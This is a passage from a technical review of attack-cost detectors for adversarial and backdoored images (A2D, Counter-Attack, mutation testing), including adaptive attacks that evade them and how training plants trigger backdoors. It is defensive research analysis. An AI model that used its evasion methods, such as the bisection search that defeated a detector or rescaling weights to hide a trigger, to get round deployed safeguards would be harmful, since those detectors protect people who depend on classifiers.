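Zhao and colleagues also give the time per step. Multiplying the average time per step by the average number of steps gives about 0.3 seconds for L-infinity BIM on a normal MNIST image, 1 second on a CIFAR10 image and 0.07 seconds on an ImageNet image, which is practical for many uses. The boundary attack takes about 3.5, 32 and 44 seconds, so it accounts for most of the running time when all four attacks run in sequence. Stopping it at its cut-off of 219 steps would still take about 21 seconds per ImageNet image. A defender with access to gradients would do better to leave it out, particularly since it was the least accurate of the four on every dataset.

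The cut-off for L-infinity BIM on ImageNet is 2 steps, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the label changes at the start of the attack. At this setting BIM caught 95.2% of adversarial examples and flagged 10.4% of normal images. A defender who wanted fewer false positives would have almost no room to lower the cut-off. The ImageNet test therefore shows that a very coarse measure can detect adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that the step count can measure small differences in robustness between large images.

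Step counts are also a coarse measure in other settings. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), PGD often needs fewer than 10 steps when it succeeds, but some images take thousands. Many inputs will therefore have the same few low step counts, while a small number will use most of the computation.

### Changing the model instead of the input

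The closest rival to A2D moves the boundary and leaves the input where it is. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, make many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, and count how often the label changes. If F is the set of mutants, the label change rate is

ς(x) = (number of mutants g in F with g(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of mutants in F).

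The linear example shows why this detects inputs near the boundary. Suppose each mutant adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to the constant b. The original image has a score of 0.82, so no mutant changes its label. BIM's adversarial example has a score of −0.02, so its label changes for the 40% of mutants that add more than 0.02.

On a real network, a mutant might have the weights of a few random neurons multiplied by −1. Wang and colleagues keep only mutants with at least 90% of the original accuracy. They do not fix the number of mutants per input, but use a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, the test computes

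p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ,

where p₁ is slightly below the cut-off for the label change rate and p₀ slightly above it. A small ratio means that the results fit a high label change rate better. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the test declares the input adversarial when the ratio falls to 0.053 and normal when it reaches 19.

For example, if p₁ is 0.05 and p₀ is 0.15, each label change divides the ratio by 3 and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 1.12. Three changes in a row are enough to flag an input, but passing one takes 27 unchanged labels in a row. Normal inputs therefore take longer to test than adversarial ones, as they do with A2D.

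With the best type of mutant, the method caught 96.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR10. It also flagged 10.3% of normal MNIST images and 26% of normal CIFAR10 images. Making one mutant took about 6 seconds for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, so a defender would have to make them in advance.

Zhao and colleagues compared A2D with this mutant-based method on the same models, setting their cut-offs so that A2D flagged no more normal images than the mutants did. Using BIM as its attack, A2D caught 99.8% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 93.0% on CIFAR10. It also needed far fewer queries than the mutants, which took 463 for a normal MNIST image and 376 for a normal CIFAR10 image. But the CIFAR10 comparison allows up to 26% false positives, which is too many for most purposes.

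A2D's lead in AUROC is less secure. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Carlini–Wagner examples from CIFAR10, A2D scored 0.918 using BIM and Wang and colleagues' mutation method scored 0.906. But Wang and colleagues had reported 0.926 for their method. On FGSM examples, they reported 0.896, almost the same as A2D's 0.899 using BIM. A2D's main advantages on this model are therefore that it is faster and needs no altered copies of the network.

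### Harmless inputs that also look fragile

At least three kinds of harmless input are also likely to lie close to the boundary:

- **Ambiguous inputs.** If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, a good model should put its boundary nearby.
- **Misclassified inputs.** An ordinary image on the wrong side of the boundary has often only just crossed it.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A model trained to tell breeds of cat apart has learned nothing about dogs, so training has not moved photographs of dogs away from its boundaries.

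Zhao and colleagues did not count misclassified or unfamiliar inputs as abnormal, because nobody made these inputs on purpose and their recorded labels are correct. They acknowledge that earlier work found that such inputs share traits with adversarial examples. But their normal test images included only those the model classified correctly, so the false-positive rates don't measure how often A2D would flag misclassified images.

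The label change rate gives an idea of the problem. Wang and colleagues measured it for ordinary test images that the model got wrong, as well as for adversarial examples. These are the averages when they altered 1% of neurons on MNIST and 0.3% on CIFAR10:

| Inputs | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Misclassified, no attack | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.1% | 19.8% |
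| FGSM | 47.6% | 14.1% |
| JSMA | 50.8% | 28.7% |
| DeepFool | 37.6% | 30.8% |

Misclassified normal images were more fragile on average than FGSM examples on CIFAR10 and Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST. A cut-off that catches most of those attacks would therefore also catch many misclassified normal images.

An earlier version of the method gave the same result with random changes to the input. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, altered each image up to 2,000 times and used a similar sequential test. On CIFAR10, at its most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 89% of the normal images that the model misclassified, but only 57% of examples made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest attacks. It also flagged 2% of correctly classified images.

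Wang and colleagues define any input that the model gets wrong as adversarial, so they count flagging a misclassified image as a success. That makes sense if the detector is meant to keep a system from acting on wrong answers. But if it is meant to detect attacks, flagging a normal image is a false alarm even when the model misclassifies it.

These results come from label change rates, and A2D's step counts might behave differently. But both methods depend on how close an input is to the decision boundary, so there is little reason to expect A2D to distinguish misclassified normal inputs from adversarial examples.

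### How many alarms would be real

On CIFAR10, the nearest-neighbour combination catches 82.9% of FGSM examples and flags 7.6% of normal images. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an FGSM attack. A million inputs then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 normal inputs:

- The detector flags 829 of the attacks.
- It also flags about 75,900 of the normal inputs.

So only about 1 alarm in 93 is real. The much better MNIST figures, 99.2% and 1.9%, still give only about 1 in 20.

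At the CIFAR10 detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real. That is less than one image in 1,000, so a test set of that size could not show whether a detector had reached it. *VoteAlign* (2026) proposes a detector designed for low false-positive rates.

Counting misclassified inputs makes the figures worse. The CIFAR10 model in this example is 90.5% accurate, so it misclassifies 95 of every 1,000 ordinary images. Suppose the detector flags 80% of these, a little less than the 89% that Wang and colleagues found with random changes. It would then flag about 76 misclassified images and 69 correctly classified ones. The false-positive rate would rise from 7.6% to about 14.5%, so a system that rejected every flagged input would reject about one ordinary image in seven. Only about 1 flagged input in 175 would be adversarial.

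## Whether the test survives an attacker who knows about it

The detection rates in the last section are for attackers who did not know about the detector. An attacker who does know can mount an adaptive attack, which has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), Lapid, Dubin and Sipper write that researchers still mostly test detectors against attackers who know nothing about them. Such tests have been unreliable. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten published detectors and concluded that the properties researchers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

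A2D depends on a property of this kind, closeness to the decision boundary, and an attacker can choose to go further past it.

### Pushing the example deeper

The linear example in the last section showed that an attacker who moves an image about twice as far as necessary can make the result take as many BIM steps to attack as the original.

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this, called the confidence κ. It changes the attack's penalty to

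h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Setting κ to 0 gives the ordinary attack. With κ = 0.82, the penalty keeps falling until the target label's logit leads by 0.82, which was the original label's lead in the linear example.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR10 images. These are the average number of BIM steps needed to change the label of the adversarial example, and the average L2 distance between the example and the original image:

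| κ | MNIST: steps | MNIST: distortion | CIFAR10: steps | CIFAR10: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 1.91 | 8.53 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.28 | 2.11 | 17.29 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 31.29 | 2.32 | 24.47 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 42.59 | 2.53 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, the step count rises 42-fold while the distortion rises by only 48%. On CIFAR10, the step count rises 25-fold and the distortion 2.4-fold, which is still a small change, equivalent to altering every colour value by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. CLEVER scores also rise, from about 0 to 0.17 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR10, so the examples are moving away from the boundary.

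When Zhao and colleagues tested BIM against model mutation in 2021, BIM's cut-offs were 122 steps on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR10. Those cut-offs were for other models, so the comparison is rough, but the CIFAR10 examples at κ = 8 almost reach the cut-off. The CIFAR10 cut-off also allowed up to 26% false positives, and a detector that allowed fewer would have a lower cut-off, which is easier to reach. On MNIST, each unit of κ adds about 5.2 steps. At that rate an attacker would reach 122 steps at a κ of about 23 and a distortion of about 4.1.

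### The adaptive attack that Zhao and colleagues ran

Zhao and colleagues argue that deeper examples need larger changes, so a second defence against large changes should catch whatever A2D misses. They tested this by raising κ from 0 to 20 against two such combinations, both of which used A2D with BIM and the Z-score detector.

On MNIST, the defender also used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images. It reproduces heavily altered images badly, so the defender flagged any input that differed too much from its reproduction. The attacker could change an image by up to 8.4 in L2 distance.

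| κ | Caught by A2D | Caught by the autoencoder | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | about 79% | 0% |
| 20 | about 97% | 100% | 0% |

A2D caught every example up to κ = 15, so its detection rate had only just begun to fall when the test ended. If the number of steps kept rising at the rate seen in the confidence experiment, an example at κ = 20 would take about 105 steps, just short of the earlier cut-off of 122. Its distortion would be about 3.8, less than half the limit. A higher κ would have tested A2D harder and left more examples for the autoencoder to detect.

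The autoencoder is also vulnerable, because it comes from MagNet, a defence that Carlini and Wagner had already broken in 2017. Marro and Lombardi note that Carlini and Wagner searched for examples that the classifier got wrong and MagNet accepted as genuine. Zhao and colleagues do not try to fool the autoencoder in their attack.

One CIFAR10 experiment combined A2D with an adversarially trained model and limited the L2 distortion to 1.6. Without A2D, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, on 21% at κ = 10 and on none from κ = 15 upward, because the attacker needed more distortion than the limit allowed. Adding A2D reduced the success rate at κ = 0 to zero and kept it at or below 3% for every κ.

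This result depends on using adversarial training and A2D together. Adversarial training pushes the distortion needed for deep examples above the limit, and A2D catches the shallow ones. On an ordinary CIFAR10 model, the confidence experiment reached 34 steps with a distortion of 0.99, well below the limit of 1.6, so A2D alone would probably miss many deep examples.

Both tests also used the same single adaptive attack. It applied one value of κ to every image, although an attacker could choose the best value for each. And κ controls the distance only indirectly, through the lead in the logits.

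### Whether an attacker can optimise a step count

A more direct attack would put the step count into the attacker's own objective. Zhao and colleagues write this as

J′(x) = J(x) + β·max(cost − attack_cost(x), 0),

where J is the usual attack loss, "cost" is the number of steps that would pass as normal and β sets the weight of the second term. In 2021 they called this attack "infeasible if not impossible", and they did not run it. Their argument has two parts. A step count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise J′. An attack that uses no gradients would have to run the detection attack at every iteration, which takes too much computation.

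The step count can stay the same when an image moves further past the boundary. In the linear example, images that are 0.102 and 0.108 past the boundary both take 11 steps, so moving from one to the other gives the attacker no signal. But the attacker can instead optimise a smooth quantity that rises with the step count, and the confidence experiment shows that the logit lead is one such quantity.

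The second part overstates the time an attacker would need. A BIM check takes roughly one second for a normal CIFAR10 image on the hardware that Zhao and colleagues used, so an attacker could run 100 checks in under two minutes.

### A detector that limits depth from both sides

An earlier detector met both objections and still failed. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, had already considered the attacker who pushes deeper. Their detector flags an input if it fails any of three tests:

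1. **Noise.** Add random Gaussian noise and measure how much the model's probabilities change. Too large a change is suspicious.
2. **Targeted steps.** Count the PGD steps needed to reach a chosen other label. Too many steps are suspicious.
3. **Untargeted steps.** Count the PGD steps needed to reach any other label. Again, too many are suspicious.

The step tests flag inputs that take too many steps to move across a decision boundary, while A2D flags inputs that take too few. Hu and colleagues observe that a normal photograph usually has a boundary close by in some direction, but random noise hardly ever crosses it. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the boundary is unstable under noise, and one pushed deep enough to be stable should take too many steps to bring back. The attacker therefore has to stop within a range of acceptable depths, which Hu and colleagues expected to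 be very hard to hit.

They tested this with an adaptive attack that minimised a weighted sum of four terms. The first made the model give the wrong label, and the second made the image stable under noise. The last two replaced the step counts by simulating one gradient step and rewarding the attacker if the label changed. They were therefore using a smooth substitute for a step count two years before A2D.

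These are the shares of adversarial examples caught on ImageNet when the attack used the cross-entropy loss. Each test, and the whole detector, flagged 20% of normal images:

| Attack's learning rate | Noise test | Targeted step test | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the targeted step test, as Hu and colleagues had predicted. Their lowest detection rate across all attacks was 49% on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR10. Feature Squeezing, an older detector, caught at most 0.3% of adversarial images on ImageNet at the same false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues did not claim their method was impervious, and they advised against using it on data like CIFAR10, where normal images are less stable under noise and lie further from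 the boundary.

### How the detector failed

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the detector had survived because the attack was weak. The attack had to minimise four terms together, which is hard, and its code used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when a model is confident than when two labels are nearly tied, so the attack could barely change images that the model classified confidently.

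The detector's own step counter had the same flaw, so its counts depended partly on how confident the model was. Tramèr and colleagues think the counter would probably have worked better with the sign of the gradient. A2D's two versions of BIM avoid this problem because their step size is fixed.

Their attack needs no gradient of the detector at all:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get an adversarial example x′ deep inside the wrong class.
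2. Consider the straight line between the original image and x′, with points x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x.
3. Try the midpoint of the current range. If it is stable under noise but takes too many steps, it is too deep, so move back towards x. If it takes few enough steps but is unstable, it is too shallow, so move towards x′.
4. Stop when a point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new x′.

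In the linear example, this can work in three tries. Suppose the noise test accepts images more than 0.05 past the boundary, and the step test accepts images less than 0.10 past it. Moving every pixel by 0.42 gives an x′ that is 0.215 past the boundary. At α = 0.5 the image is 0.005 past and fails the noise test. At α = 0.75 it is 0.11 past and fails the step test. At α = 0.625 it is about 0.058 past and passes both.

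Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α per image, which took several minutes and sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001. Halving the range 14 times reaches that precision. Hu and colleagues report that checking a normal image takes roughly 5 seconds, so 14 checks would take little more than a minute.

The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR10 and below 1% on ImageNet, under the same distortion limits as the original tests. The detector flagged none of the examples.

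The method works because depth changes gradually along a path. If one end is too shallow and the other too deep, the attacker passes through every depth in between and only has to find one that the detector accepts. A detector could prevent this only by rejecting every depth on the path, but it would then risk rejecting normal images too. A2D is an easier target because it only sets a minimum number of steps. The attacker can take any example that is deep enough and search back along the path for the least distorted one that is still deep enough.

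Tramèr and colleagues also copied a normal input more directly, in an attack on a similar detector based on noise. They chose a normal image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the normal image. This cut accuracy on CIFAR10 to 17%, and to 0% once they averaged over the detector's random noise. Matching logits gives an attacker another smooth objective to try against A2D, though it would not guarantee a matching step count.

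Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already withstood adaptive attacks designed by their inventors. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

A defender could train the detector on attacks aimed at it, as Lapid and colleagues do with neural-network detectors. A2D has little to retrain. A defender could add high-confidence examples to the nearest-neighbour version's store, but this would not help once the examples' step counts matched those of normal images.

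### A guarantee within a fixed radius

A detector based on attack cost can offer a guarantee if its attack is exact. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds within a radius ε. Otherwise it returns the model's usual label. No adversarial example within ε of the original can get through:

1. Suppose x′ is within ε of x and the model gives them different labels.
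2. Then x is also within ε of x′, so an exact attack on x′ succeeds and Counter-Attack flags it.

The proof holds for any classifier, regardless of how the attacker found x′ or what they know about the detector. The input x′ is fragile because a small change turns it back into the original image, which has a different label.

The guarantee also covers other norms, though less efficiently. The L2 size of a change is never smaller than its largest single-pixel change, so a check with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 also stops every L2 change up to 0.1. An L2 check on MNIST, by contrast, needs a radius of 2.8 to stop every L-infinity change up to 0.1.

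A2D can be seen as an approximate version of Counter-Attack. If BIM succeeds within 10 steps of size 0.01, the boundary is at most 0.10 away, so a detector with a cut-off of 10 steps flags only inputs that Counter-Attack would flag at a radius of 0.10, though it may miss some of them.

### Attacks from outside the radius

An attacker who can move further than ε may be able to fool Counter-Attack. To do so, they must find a wrongly labelled point x′ where every point within ε has the same label. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a point exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete (Theorem 4.3). Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Most computer scientists believe it is strictly harder than NP.

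In the worst case, fooling Counter-Attack is harder than running it, whereas the defender usually has the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi also prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while attacking a finished network is NP-complete.

Like Marro and Lombardi's other theorems, this one concerns the hardest networks and inputs. An attacker can pass the test on the linear classifier with ε = 0.1 by moving each pixel by 0.31. They expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

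### What an inexact attack loses

An exact attack is too slow for most networks people use. With an ordinary attack, every input the test flags is still fragile, but the attack may miss a nearby boundary, so the test can't guarantee that unflagged inputs are robust.

An attacker could exploit this in the two-unit network from earlier, where BIM gets stuck at 0.5. An input of 0.75 has label B, and moving it by 0.25 to 0.5 changes the label to A. With ε = 0.25, exact Counter-Attack flags the new input, but a version that uses BIM does not.

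For the same reason, the small average errors that Marro and Lombardi measured for attacks on ordinary test images are weak evidence of security. An attacker can look for the few inputs on which the defender's attack does badly, rather than choosing inputs at random.

If the defender instead uses a verifier's lower bound and accepts only inputs with a proven distance above ε, the guarantee holds, but the detector also flags robust inputs that the verifier could not prove robust in time. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the verifier with an ordinary attack, which can quickly identify many fragile inputs while the verifier clears many robust ones. To keep the guarantee, the defender must still flag any input that remains undecided.

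The verifier's code also has to be correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler et al. (2025) found that one published program certified an input as robust whenever all the model's outputs were equal. An attacker with access to the model could use gradient descent to find such inputs, and the program would certify them at any radius.

### Fragile normal inputs

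Counter-Attack flags every input whose minimal perturbation is ε or less, including normal ones. With ε set to 0.1, it would flag every correctly classified image in Durgule's test of a normally trained model, because the model had zero robust accuracy at that radius. A larger ε forces attackers to make bigger changes, but Counter-Attack then flags more normal inputs too.

Faster verification would not solve this problem. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that it isn't robust if its margins are small. Counter-Attack would run very fast on such a model but would flag almost every input.

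How often inputs are flagged therefore depends mainly on how robust the model already is. Marro and Lombardi see Counter-Attack as an addition to robust training, and suggest passing flagged inputs to a slower but more reliable classifier, such as a person.

### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that can reject anything suspicious has at most a factor-of-two advantage in radius over a classifier that must always give the right label.

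Suppose a model with a detector gives a normal input x its correct label and, for every point within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the point. Tramèr builds a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x and never rejects anything:

1. Given an input x̂ within ε/2 of x, run the detector. If it accepts x̂, use the model's label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any accepted point within ε/2 of x̂ and use that point's label.

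Such a point must exist, because x is one. Any point found in step 2 is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so it is within ε of x. The detector accepted it, so its label is correct. The classifier is impractical because the search in step 2 can be extremely slow.

The reverse construction is Counter-Attack with a radius of ε/2. Suppose the model gives the correct label everywhere within ε/2 of x, and Counter-Attack accepts an input x̂ within ε of x. Acceptance means that the model gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the model labels x̂ correctly. This result is stronger than Marro and Lombardi's for normal inputs that the model labels correctly and Counter-Attack accepts. With a radius of 0.1, no adversarial example within 0.2 of such an input can pass. As before, the drawback is that the detector rejects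 every normal input on which the model is not robust at ε/2.

Tramèr uses the first construction to check published results. A detector's error rate under attack is at most the sum of its false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses, and the model's ordinary error rate. One CIFAR10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy against L2 changes up to 2.9, and therefore that a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 exists. The best classifier known at the time had 30%. The results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known.

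This doesn't prove that the 12 results are wrong, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. But Tramèr argues that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Most of the 14 detectors had also been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Results for detectors with proven guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR10, the best certified detector had 37% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

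Passing Tramèr's check is not strong evidence that a detector works. Hu and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with 7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5% for the best one known. Its results therefore looked only slightly too good, even though Tramèr and colleagues had completely broken it.

The same calculation can be used to judge A2D's adaptive results. The Z-score detector flags about 10% of normal images by design. On CIFAR10, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of images within an L2 distance of 1.6. If that held for every possible attack, it would imply a classifier whose accuracy at a radius of 0.8 is 87% minus the model's ordinary error rate. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% accuracy at a radius of 0.85. So unless the model misclassifies about a fifth of ordinary images, a stronger attack probably exists.

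The MNIST result is much less plausible as a general claim. No attack succeeded within an L2 distance of 8.4. If that held for every attack, it would imply a classifier with up to 90% accuracy at 4.2, but the best classifier Tramèr lists had 0% at 4.45. Tramèr also notes that a limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. A limit of 8.4 is almost as large, so an attacker could often replace the digit with a genuine image of another one, which would contain nothing abnormal for A2D or the autoencoder to detect.

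## Telling backdoored inputs from normal inputs

Adversarial examples tend to be easier to attack than normal inputs. Zhao and colleagues predict that backdoored inputs will be harder to attack, because the trigger should make their labels unusually hard to change.

### How training builds in a trigger

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and giving them the target label. These images come from one or more source classes, which are the classes the trigger is meant to affect. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, note that the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier and that an ordinary test set won't reveal the backdoor.

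Each poisoned image still contains all the features that would normally lead a model to its true label. A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after someone stamps a trigger on it, so training can only make the model answer "frog" if the trigger outweighs all the evidence for "bird".

The three-pixel linear classifier from the first section can show the effect. Add a fourth pixel t, which is 0 in normal images and 1 when the trigger is present, and a unit h = max(t − 0.5, 0) that responds to it. Let the new score be

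g = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.3 − 20h,

with a negative score meaning the target label. The normal image still scores 0.82 and is still 0.205 from the boundary under the L-infinity norm. With the trigger, h is 0.5 and the score is −9.18. Moving every pixel by ε in the most useful direction now raises the score by 24ε, so the distance to the boundary is 9.18 / 24, or about 0.38. The triggered image is nearly twice as robust as the normal one.

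In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real networks. They compared hidden activations for the same images with and without the trigger, and averaged the differences into a single direction. On average over 33 backdoored models, removing that direction from the weights cut the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The wrong label in these models therefore seems to depend mostly on one internal feature that matters little for classifying normal images.

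### CLEVER scores of backdoored inputs

Zhao and colleagues checked their prediction with CLEVER, the gradient-based estimate of the minimal perturbation. They trained an MNIST model with a BadNets backdoor, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, and scored 100 normal images and their backdoored versions.

| Label change measured | Normal | Backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To any other label | 0.0098 | 0.0200 | 2.0 |
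| To the second most likely label | 0.0173 | 0.0432 | 2.5 |
| To the fifth most likely label | 0.0181 | 0.0483 | 2.7 |
| To the least likely label | 0.0187 | 0.0489 | 2.6 |

The difference is clear and in the predicted direction on all four measures, but it comes from one model, one dataset and one attack with a visible trigger. Zhao and colleagues did not publish attack costs for backdoored inputs; they inferred from the CLEVER scores that these costs would differ in a similar way.

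Normal images scored 0.0098 on this model but 0.0069 on a clean model with the same architecture, which is another sign that a cut-off chosen for one model may not work for another.

### Why A2D stops after two steps

The obvious detector would run BIM, the small-step gradient attack, until the label changed, and flag inputs with unusually high step counts. Zhao and colleagues rejected this because a robust input takes many steps to attack. They replaced the step count with a hidden-layer measurement:

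1. Choose a hidden layer, such as a convolutional layer, and an acceptable false-positive rate r.
2. Run two steps of BIM on each of N normal images. After the second step, record M, the largest output of any unit in the layer.
3. Sort the N values and use the (r × N)th largest as the threshold. With 1,000 images and a rate of 1%, this is the tenth largest.
4. Run two steps of BIM on each incoming input and flag it if its M is above the threshold.

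The defender needs no backdoored examples. Zhao and colleagues reason that a trigger produces very strong features, which should still be strong after two attack steps and take many more to overcome. Detection took about 0.053 seconds per image.

Efficiency is a weaker argument than it first seems, because a defender could stop BIM as soon as an input passed the cut-off instead of running it to the end on very robust inputs. Normal inputs would still be slow to check, but a defender who runs BIM to detect adversarial examples already does much of that computation.

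M also probably doesn't measure attack cost, since it doesn't depend on whether or when the label changes. BIM took an average of 148 steps on normal MNIST images in the earlier experiments, so after only two steps M probably reflects mainly how strongly the layer responded to the original input.

M can change even when robustness does not. In the four-pixel example, the trigger unit outputs 0.5 and has an outgoing weight of −20. Dividing its incoming weight and constant by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 gives an output of 0.05 and a weight of −200. Every score, the minimal perturbation and BIM's step count stay the same. An attacker who supplies the finished model could use this rescaling to hide the trigger from A2D. Zhao and colleagues argue against using hidden-neuron states as a general indicator, partly because an adversary could easily control them.

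The simplest check would be to repeat the experiments without the attack steps and see whether the results got worse. Zhao and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their results show that the detector works on the backdoors they tested, but not that the attack steps help.

### Results against activation clustering and STRIP

Zhao and colleagues compared A2D with two earlier detectors, activation clustering and STRIP. Activation clustering groups inputs by their hidden-layer outputs, on the assumption that backdoored inputs form their own group. STRIP blends the input with several other images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If the predicted label rarely changes, the input probably carries a trigger.

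These are the AUROCs for five backdoor attacks on CIFAR10:

| Attack | Trigger | A2D | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
| PhysicalBA | fixed patch | 0.966 | 0.928 | 0.835 |
| ISSBA | different for each image | 0.969 | 1.000 | below 0.5 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 0.910 | 0.810 | below 0.5 |
| TUAP | optimised pattern | 0.968 | 0.859 | below 0.5 |
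| Average | | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.658 |

STRIP's average counts each result below 0.5 as 0.5, so the true average is lower. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* that blending can destroy a faint trigger, which could explain STRIP's failures. With faint triggers, STRIP caught 63% of backdoored images on Fashion-MNIST and 74% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset.

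A2D is better than activation clustering mainly on WaNet and TUAP. Clustering separated ISSBA inputs from normal ones perfectly, perhaps because it uses the whole pattern of activations, whereas A2D keeps only the largest. Clustering also had the advantage of seeing backdoored examples in advance, which it needs and A2D does not.

Zhao and colleagues also fixed the false-positive rate and compared how many BadNets images each method caught on GTSRB, MNIST and CIFAR10. At 1% false positives, A2D caught 98.8% on average, clustering 98.6% and STRIP 26.5%. At 10%, all three caught more than 96%. A2D and clustering are practically equal on BadNets, the attack A2D detects best. They don't report these figures for WaNet, where a random normal image looks more suspicious than a random backdoored one about 9% of the time.

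A defender may not have 1,000 trustworthy images to set the threshold. With 100 images and a target of 1% false positives, the threshold is the largest of the 100 values. The actual false-positive rate was 3.6% on GTSRB, 1.4% on MNIST and 1.1% on CIFAR10, and A2D still caught at least 97% of BadNets images. A hundred images are too few to achieve a target of zero, because a new normal image has about a 1% chance of having a value above the largest of the 100.

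### Detectors that do measure distance

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) tested the original idea more directly. They first estimated the radius of random noise that images could withstand, using 200 clean and 200 backdoored images for each of six triggers on five datasets. Backdoored images had the larger average radius in 29 of the 30 combinations. On CIFAR10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with the BadNets trigger. As with randomized smoothing, these radii describe behaviour under random noise, and the nearest decision boundary may be much closer.

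Their detector instead uses an attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the label of each of 500 normal images. Like A2D's Z-score detector, it then flags a new input whose estimate is too many standard deviations from the mean, but it flags estimates both above and below the mean.

For a false-positive rate of 15%, the cut-off is about 1.44 standard deviations, assuming the distances of normal images follow a Gaussian distribution. If the distances have a long tail of large values, as Bosman and colleagues found, extra false alarms will fall on the side where backdoored inputs should be. On speech recordings, a cut-off set for 15% produced an actual false-positive rate of 20% to 22%.

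Rajabi and colleagues report an F1-score, which they define as the harmonic mean of the share of backdoored inputs caught and the share of normal inputs passed. With BIM as the attack, the detector scored higher than STRIP in 24 of 30 combinations and tied in three.

| Dataset | Attack distance (BIM) | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
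| GTSRB | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Flower102 (flowers) | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.45 to 0.88 |

This is better evidence for the robustness hypothesis than A2D's own results, because the detector actually measures distance. But the score of 0.08 for BadNets on flowers shows where the hypothesis can fail. The trigger there is a white square, and many of the flowers are white. A detector based on image frequencies scored 0.99 on every SVHN trigger, so distance isn't always the best signal.

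Activation clustering never scored above 0.46 in these tests, although it did well in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The two evaluations use different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that clustering's performance depends heavily on how researchers set it up. This makes A2D's lead over it hard to interpret.

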